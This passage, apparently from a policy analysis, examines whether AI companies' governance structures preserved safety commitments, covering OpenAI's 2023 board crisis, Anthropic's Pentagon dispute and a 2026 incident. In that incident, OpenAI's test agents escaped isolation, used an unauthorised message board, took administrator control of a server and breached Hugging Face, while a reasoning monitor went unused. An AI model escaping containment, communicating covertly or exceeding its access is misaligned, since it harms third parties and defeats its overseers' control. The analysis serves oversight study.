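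Karnofsky's argument identifies a real problem, but it is at least as good a reason to let someone else assess the models as it is to drop the promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves partway toward outside assessment by providing for regular risk reports and external review of them. An outside reviewer who finds a serious danger can now embarrass Anthropic, but the finding no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally.

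Some critics had expected the withdrawal. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic blamed competitors, but the two pressures are hard to separate because a company that falls behind its rivals will also struggle to raise money. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round came three months after the withdrawal, which fits Weiss's argument, but the timing is weak evidence because Anthropic has raised money so often.

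Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May. They apparently did not restore the promise, because in July the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to reverse the change. Anthropic withdrew the promise while the founders who made it in 2023 were still running the company. Having cautious founders may explain why Anthropic made such a strong promise, but it was not enough to keep the promise in place.

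### xAI's record has no "before"

The table compares the dates of xAI's changes in structure with those of its safety commitments and releases.

| Date | Structure | Safety commitments and releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Benefit corporation | Did not sign the White House commitments |
| May 2024 | Reportedly ended benefit status | Signed the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | Ordinary corporation | Published a draft framework, largely placeholders |
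| August 2025 | Ordinary corporation | Published a fuller framework six months after the Seoul deadline, then released a model above its own limit |
| June 2026 | Part of listed SpaceX | Little evidence yet |

xAI's August 2025 release of Grok Code Fast 1 is among the clearest apparent breaches by any of these companies. One week earlier, xAI had promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. She replies that models able to act on their own, as coding models often do, may pose a greater risk of escaping control. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

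xAI made hardly any safety commitments while it was a benefit corporation, so there is no earlier record to show whether losing that status made a difference. Musk controlled the company before and after the change. Even if xAI had remained a benefit corporation, he could have ignored the duties that came with that status unless another stockholder had been willing and able to sue.

It is too early to judge the effect of SpaceX's listing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, but that evidence runs only to early June. Meta rose from sixth to fourth over the same period without any change in who controlled it.

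### Companies that kept their structure retreated too

Google DeepMind and Meta are the comparison group. The Future of Life Institute criticised both, along with two other companies, for retreating from pledges to pause. Some of the four made their pledges depend on what competitors did, which at least one of the institute's reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

| Company | Change in structure | Change to pause pledge |
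| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Restructured in October 2025 | Exception for rivals' releases added in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Trust held a board majority for a time between May 2025 and May 2026 | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | None since the 2023 merger | Weakened or voided by June 2026 |
| Meta | None | Weakened or voided by June 2026 |

A dispute over adherence also arose at Google, whose structure had stayed the same. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. According to Gallagher, Google first told The Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further tests. A week later, Google released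 Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began in the same month, so it would be a mistake to attribute that dispute to the restructuring alone.

The simplest explanation for the companies' shared retreat is that every company had more to lose by pausing as the models improved and competition intensified. The companies' newer statements support this explanation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under terms that outsiders could verify, and none promised to stop first.

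This is strong evidence against the idea that a mission-protecting body is enough to preserve a burdensome promise while competitors are free to ignore it. It is weaker evidence that structure makes no difference. All four companies weakened their commitments, but they started with different ones and weakened them by different amounts. Gallagher regards Anthropic's original policy as the strongest commitment any leading developer had made, so Anthropic also had the most to give up. It kept its promise for 29 months, while OpenAI's original limit on risky releases lasted about 16. The structural explanation would predict the reverse, since OpenAI's nonprofit had far more power during those months than Anthropic's Trust did, but two companies are too few to settle the question.

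The comparison group is also flawed, because difference in differences assumes that the companies under study do not influence the ones they are compared with, and AI developers plainly influence each other. Kaplan cited competitors' behavior as a reason for Anthropic's withdrawal, and OpenAI's exception applies only when a rival acts. Anthropic might have kept its promise if Google and Meta had been controlled by bodies determined to keep theirs. The shared retreat is therefore compatible with Fan and Nguyen's case for a legal requirement that applies to every AI start-up.

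Withdrawing a promise can also be a sign that a company took it seriously. Anthropic's leaders thought their policy might force them to stop, so they changed it openly and gave their reasons. xAI kept the 50% limit in its written policy but released a model that exceeded it. A tally of weakened pledges would count Anthropic's change against it but leave out xAI's release.

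## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and four days later it agreed to reinstate him. Removing the chief executive is the most drastic step that a body meant to protect a company's mission can take, and no other attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's Trust is publicly known. The episode is therefore the best available evidence on whether such a body can prevail when managers, staff and investors oppose it.

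### From dismissal to return

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders held no equity in OpenAI.

On November 16, Sutskever and the outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI (2023) announced the next day that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman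 as chairman, and he quit the company.

On Sunday, November 19, the directors decided against bringing Altman back. They replaced Murati, who supported his return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, apologised and signed too. According to Fortune (2023), one of OpenAI's investors had reportedly helped draft the letter.

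The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that deal in doubt, as Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. The departing directors won some concessions, as Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first and OpenAI promised an independent review. Plans for the share sale resumed within days.

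### What the trial did and did not settle

Much of what outsiders now know about those days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued in 2024, claiming that the company had betrayed its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of evidence, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims on May 18 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

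The jury based its finding on a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The trial therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Altman had misled his directors. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that he had lied or misled people. Altman told the court he disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice.

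The witnesses spoke under oath, which makes their accounts more valuable than the anonymous reports of 2023, but several had a personal interest in how the events were judged. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision over which they had lost their board seats. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI that Calcalist put at around $7 billion, so his criticism of Altman went against his financial interest, which makes it more credible.

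### Was the dismissal about safety?

A committee made up of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review that OpenAI had promised. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not oblige it to.

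Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they had a reason to prefer a finding that would end the dispute. OpenAI also released only a summary of the findings. Shivon Zilis, a former director and an ally of Musk, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. But the summary partly supported the old board, concluding that its public statement, including the charge that Altman lacked candour, had accurately described the directors' reasons.

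The former directors' testimony largely agrees with the review. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's statement that a "pattern of behavior", not any one action, led to the dismissal. McCauley said that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior managers had complained. Neither seems to have said that a dangerous model prompted the vote.

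However, the directors say that safety was among the things they were not told about. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis said that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the launch. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board's pre-release review.

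Sutskever included a similar episode, about GPT-4 Turbo, in a 52-page memo for the outside directors. But in October 2025 he admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had ultimately gone through the safety board, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had relied on what Murati told him. Murati described her own concerns about Altman as "completely management related".

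The evidence does not show that the nonprofit dismissed Altman to enforce a particular safety commitment. OpenAI had not yet published its Preparedness Framework, so there were few specific promises to enforce. The loss of trust still mattered a great deal for safety, because outside directors can halt a dangerous release only if somebody tells them about the danger, and these directors had concluded that they could not rely on the chief executive to do so. Sutskever made this connection in his memo, accusing Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

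David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive falsely claiming that a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000, and he was assuming that the accusation was true. His reasoning is still sound, because a board that overlooks a false report about a harmless model has no reason to expect honesty when a model is dangerous.

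### Where the leverage lay

The dismissal was legally effective. Four of six directors voted for it, and no court overturned it. Some investors considered suing, but the board gave way within days. The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work for that person.

The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. That comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees, although other shareholders could sell too. Some investors considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero after the dismissal, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Money was probably not the employees' only motive. In their letter, they accused the directors of undermining the company's mission. Staff had also pressured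 Sutskever to change sides, and many employees may have thought the decision unfair.

On its own, owning shares also gave employees a reason not to resign, because a mass departure would have made the shares nearly worthless. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's lawyers finished the work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours. Employees could have moved together to a company with enough computing power to continue their research, and because Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, they would not have had to start again from nothing.

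The threat was effective even against directors who were prepared to let OpenAI collapse. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since a charity that exists to make AI safe should sometimes be willing to close its business. But closing OpenAI in November 2023 would not have stopped the work, because the same researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, where the charity would have had no authority over them.

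Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed the idea. The other directors were more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever later voted to bring Altman back because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

The staff and Microsoft then influenced who would oversee Altman. The employees' letter had suggested Taylor as a director, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and he became chairman. Microsoft executives discussed other candidates with Altman by text message. Nadella objected to two people with ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in 2024. According to GeekWire,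 Nadella told the court that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board was free to do so, but the directors had just seen what could happen if they acted without Microsoft's support.

### Weak in principle, or badly used?

Many people take the crisis as proof that a nonprofit cannot control a company that depends on investors. The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift comes close to this view in its argument about the power of employees and suppliers, and adds that a public benefit corporation would probably have fared no better. The chapter describes its account of the crisis as speculative, but later testimony supports it on Microsoft's role and on how quickly the staff united. The crisis cannot show whether employees would have united against a board that had explained itself.

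This board explained very little. WilmerHale found that the directors had rushed the decision without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever blamed the haste on the board's inexperience. His memo named several people the directors might want to question, but he knew of no discussion of following up, and it had not occurred to him to speak to them himself. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

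The directors also failed to win over the people they needed most. Nadella called the situation "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers about their reasons, according to Courthouse News. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that even Shear, whom they had chosen as chief executive, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Toner complained that Murati did not tell her team how much her own criticisms had contributed to the decision, but the directors had made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend that decision.

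Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had considered a dismissal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. A long investigation might have given Altman time to rebuild a majority. These concerns justify the directors' secrecy before the vote, but not their failure to explain the decision afterwards.

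Some of these mistakes also had a cause that better directors would have faced. Under questioning, Nadella said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. If it had none, the directors had nobody of their own to check Murati's screenshots, prepare a public explanation or speak to OpenAI's staff. Their evidence came from two executives who both changed sides. By contrast, Microsoft's agreements entitled it to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. A board that suspects those leaders of dishonesty therefore needs another source of information.

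The nonprofit had no money to reassure employees either. A charity with a large independent fund could have offered to buy their shares if Thrive withdrew. It would have had far more trouble replacing Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion and built supercomputers for OpenAI. Independent staff and money would have helped the board deal with the confusion and the threat to the share sale, but much less with the loss of computing power.

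The three explanations lead to different predictions about a future attempt to dismiss a chief executive.

| Explanation | Anthropic's Trust | Today's OpenAI nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit control is weak in principle | The attempt fails if staff and suppliers side with management, however well the trustees prepare | The same, with more employee wealth at stake than in 2023 |
| The 2023 board acted badly | Experienced trustees with evidence and a clear explanation can make a dismissal last | The more experienced directors can make it last too, if they want to |
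| Control needs independent money, staff and communication | The attempt fails unless the trustees have their own investigators, funds and a way to reach employees | The attempt fails until the Foundation has safety staff of its own and wealth that does not depend on OpenAI |

The explanation based on resources fits the events best, because it accounts for several of the directors' mistakes as well as their defeat. It is discouraging for both companies. The Trust would have to get its information and resources from the managers it might want to remove. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI's shares, so it would shrink in such a crisis. The Foundation's board also overlaps with the board of the business, which makes it less likely than the 2023 board to attempt a dismissal.

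Suppliers may have less power over OpenAI than they did in November 2023. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud provider. Anthropic has several large suppliers, so none is in the position Microsoft held then. At Anthropic, the founders would be a greater obstacle to the board than the suppliers, especially if employees sided with the founders.

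Dismissing a popular chief executive is also the hardest action a body charged with protecting a company's mission could take. Employees who would resign over a dismissal might accept a month's delay to a model, especially if they doubted its safety. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested caused no public revolt. The 2023 crisis is therefore strong evidence about who can remove the head of an AI company, but much weaker evidence about who can make the company finish a safety test.

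## Two tests in 2026: the Pentagon dispute and the Hugging Face breach

Outsiders learn more about a board of trustees or a safety committee when keeping a commitment would lose the company a customer or delay its research, because they can then see whether the body uses its power. Two such crises became public in 2026. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

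Public crises probably make oversight look weaker than it is, because outsiders rarely hear of the plans that a committee quietly stopped.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would have removed both limits wherever the law allowed those uses.

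Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

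The contract was a small sacrifice because its full value was about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The supply-chain label threatened much more, because it affected what other companies could buy. Private investors still put $65 billion into Anthropic in May, so the dispute doesn't seem to have frightened them. The episode is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will defy a powerful customer, but it only weakly supports the claim that Anthropic would defy its investors.

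Anthropic was willing to work for the military. It wanted assurances about fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which left room for human-controlled weapons and surveillance abroad. The Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic among the companies that retreated from earlier bans on military use, and a critic could fairly say that it was defending what remained of a policy it had already relaxed. Even so, it kept the remaining limits when the government threatened to punish it for them.

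### What the competitors accepted

Hegseth's order applied to the department's AI contracts in general, so Anthropic's competitors faced much the same demand. OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints and signed a contract. Google later signed a military deal. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who had campaigned against it, wrote that its restrictions were weaker than OpenAI's.

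If Turner is right, Anthropic held out for the most, OpenAI for less and Google for the least. The structural explanation predicts roughly this order, because Google is the only one of the three without a mission-protecting body. But the comparison between OpenAI and Google relies on the account of one former employee who resigned over the issue. The companies also signed at different times, and Google negotiated after seeing what happened to Anthropic. xAI is a less useful comparison whatever terms it accepted, because Elon Musk controls the company and its choice would mainly reflect his views.

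OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might have had a say in the contract if the company treated it as a safety matter. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the contract.

### The structure or the founders?

Legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that structure explains why Anthropic and OpenAI behaved differently. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they distinguish two kinds of company under nonprofit control. A "socially oriented" company, which is how they classify Anthropic, exists mainly to carry out its mission, and the role of the body above it is to govern rather than to collect profits. An "income-generating" company runs a competitive business and uses its surplus to pay for charitable work elsewhere.

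OpenAI used to belong to the first group. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the 2025 restructuring moved it into the second, because the company may now distribute profits and the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend its share on work such as health programmes and disease research. OpenAI's directors can therefore defend a Pentagon contract as income that will eventually help cure diseases. Anthropic has no charitable parent to fund, so its directors would have to defend such a contract as part of building safe AI, which is harder if the contract allows autonomous weapons.

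This account plausibly explains how each board could justify its decision, but it is weaker at explaining why the companies decided as they did, and part of the legal text counts against it. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's may weigh them. If military use is a safety matter, OpenAI signed even though its directors had the stricter duty, while Anthropic refused. The argument is strongest if OpenAI's directors did not regard the contract as a safety matter, but outsiders do not know how they regarded it.

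The rival explanation is that Anthropic's founders would have refused under any structure. Hegseth dealt with Amodei, a founder, and the company answered within two days. The Trust has no vote on contracts, and its only known actions are appointments. It is unclear whether Amodei consulted the trustees or the other directors, so nobody can credit the Trust or the board with the refusal, though either may have encouraged it.

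Anthropic's conduct that same week supports the founders' explanation. On February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei, the company published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the promise to pause. The timing is probably a coincidence, since a company does not rewrite such a policy in a day. But Anthropic gave up one commitment and defended another under the same legal form and the same leaders, so its form cannot explain the difference. The leaders' views can explain it, because they had come to see the pause promise as harmful and still believed in the two limits.

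The founders' beliefs are not a complete explanation either, because founders need enough control to act on them. Turner's proposal for limits on military work stalled at Google even though it reached Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. Even if Hassabis had agreed, Alphabet could have signed the deal over his objections. Amodei had no parent company that could overrule him. That difference is structural, but it doesn't depend on a trust or on public benefit status. Mark Zuckerberg could refuse a Pentagon contract just as easily at Meta, an ordinary corporation.

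A case in which the founders wanted to accept a contract and the trustees objected would separate the two explanations. None is publicly known.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had used two legal designations against Anthropic, so the company challenged them in two courts. On August 27, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

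On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that the law requires.

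That request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

A trust or a charity can protect a company's commitment from investors, but it cannot stop a government from punishing the company for keeping it. If the appeals ruling stands, AI developers of every corporate form will have more reason to accept the government's terms. Their commitments on military use may then become more alike for a reason unrelated to investors or competitors.

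### How OpenAI missed the danger

The Hugging Face breach tested whether the people responsible for safety learn of a danger early enough to act. It happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and OpenAI was supposed to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The table, based mainly on OpenAI's technical report of August 26, shows what people at the company knew and decided, and whether the SSC is known to have taken part.

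| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Known role of the SSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | None |
| July 5–7 | Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. They fixed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests | None |
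| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None |
| July 16–21 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected its agents to it on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21 | OpenAI was briefing the committee on new security controls by July 21 |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved and stopped training the one mainly responsible | Overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident |
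| August | OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and restarted its largest run on August 28 | The committee's part in either decision is unclear |

"None" in the table means no role is publicly known. As of September, Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier isolation failures. The committee might have known and agreed with the staff, or it might have learned of the problem after Hugging Face did.

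The second possibility seems more likely. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent use it in May. If that information had not reached OpenAI's incident managers, it probably had not reached a committee of part-time directors either.

OpenAI had three opportunities to stop. In May, it was perhaps hard to see how significant the signs were. The June decision is harder to defend because responders already knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the network from an internal server. By July 7, when the tests resumed, OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise and knew that it had made its repairs in two days. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

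The company has been less open about why its staff continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether staff felt pressure to finish the tests or misjudged the danger. Pressure to finish would support the view that commercial incentives overrode safety, while a misjudgment could also happen at a charity with no investors.

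Hugging Face also discovered the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its data. Once OpenAI learned of its models' role, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

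Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that its directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The breach is weak evidence of noncompliance because staff, not directors, made the decisions known to have gone wrong, and a careless decision is not necessarily made for profit.

### A committee built around releases

The model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so the SSC had no launch to delay. The committee may also have the right to stop an internal test, but its members would have to know that the test was going wrong, and these agents took only days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers.

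The committee could have helped earlier by insisting on better safeguards. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Checking whether such monitoring covered every dangerous test would have suited the committee, since it requires no split-second decision.

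The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, before the breach, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that its requests for more information before a final review had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

This is the best evidence that either company's mission-protecting body has changed a safety decision, and it fits the structural explanation. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A three-day delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a three-month delay that let a competitor launch first. It is also unclear why managers didn't resist. They may respect the committee, or they may never have lost much by agreeing with it.

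Kolter's testimony also doesn't establish when the delays happened. If they came before October 2025, the nonprofit still had full control of the business. If they came later, they would be evidence that the restructured company can delay releases too. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the dates, which would reveal hardly any commercial secrets so long after the releases.

### Reforms and investigations

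OpenAI first responded by putting the investigation under the committee's oversight. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was working with outside advisers and would publish a technical report, which it did a month later. The committee's role is a good sign, but it began after the damage was done. The committee also had a reason to be lenient about its own oversight of the company's testing, which a full inquiry would have to examine.

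Most of the reforms strengthen the controls that OpenAI's own managers exercise. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company promised clearer rules on which problems staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

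These changes would probably do more to prevent another such breach than giving the committee a new power, because on-call engineers can react in minutes. But OpenAI adopted them voluntarily and could drop them. A safety committee with enough staff could check whether the company follows its new rules when a pause would delay an important model.

In November OpenAI also began letting four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors could give the committee a source of information other than management, which the 2023 board lacked, but only if they report serious findings directly to the committee as well as to the managers whose work they assess.

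California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the breach, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI's restructuring agreements help his office by requiring the leaders of the nonprofit and the business to meet his staff regularly and by letting him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He can therefore ask when the SSC learned of the warnings and whether it had the staff to follow them up. No official has comparable rights over Anthropic's Trust. If the investigation uncovers what the committee knew, the state supervision that comes with nonprofit control may prove to be its most useful part in this crisis.

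OpenAI has also asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Stronger rules would bind its competitors too, so the request could reflect both sincere concern for safety and a wish not to bear the costs alone. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so federal scrutiny does not depend on whether a charity controls the company.

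### Anthropic and Meta had incidents too

Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after the companies accidentally left them in environments without proper isolation. Anthropic published an account of three such incidents on July 30. The three companies have different forms of control, none of which reliably prevented this kind of failure.

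The coalition considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious in scale, sophistication and impact. Its severity may reflect worse oversight, a more capable model or a more dangerous test. The number of incidents is no better a basis for comparing companies, because Anthropic found its three by investigating its own tests, and a company that has reported none may have been careful, lucky or less inclined to look.

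## Reorganisations that dissolved safety teams

A company can stop keeping a promise without a public crisis or any change to the promise's wording. A promise to test every new model requires people to run the tests, computing time, and a manager who hears the results early enough to delay a launch. If the company gives the testers other work, the promise stays on its website, not yet broken. The breach may come months later, and outsiders may never connect it to the reorganisation.

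Managers can usually reorganise safety teams on their own. OpenAI had to publish a new framework to loosen its safety rules in April 2025, but it can move a research team with a memo to staff. A body set up to protect the company's mission would miss such a move if it reviewed only releases and published policies.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company made an unusually specific promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, mainly the specialised chips that train and run models. The promise covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by that July, not a fifth of whatever it might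 buy later.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set its researchers' computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. According to these sources, the company's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

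The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which confirms the shortage but not its size.

Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is well below an even pace, but it is consistent with a plan to supply most of the computing at the end. The promise was so vague that OpenAI could almost not have broken it in the first year, and the team had no figure to cite when managers turned down its requests.

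The team also lost Sutskever, who never returned to work after the board crisis of November 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's computing problems then got worse, and described him as the only member with enough standing in the company to win it more computing power. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the promise had depended on one executive's influence, even though a charity had full control of the business throughout.

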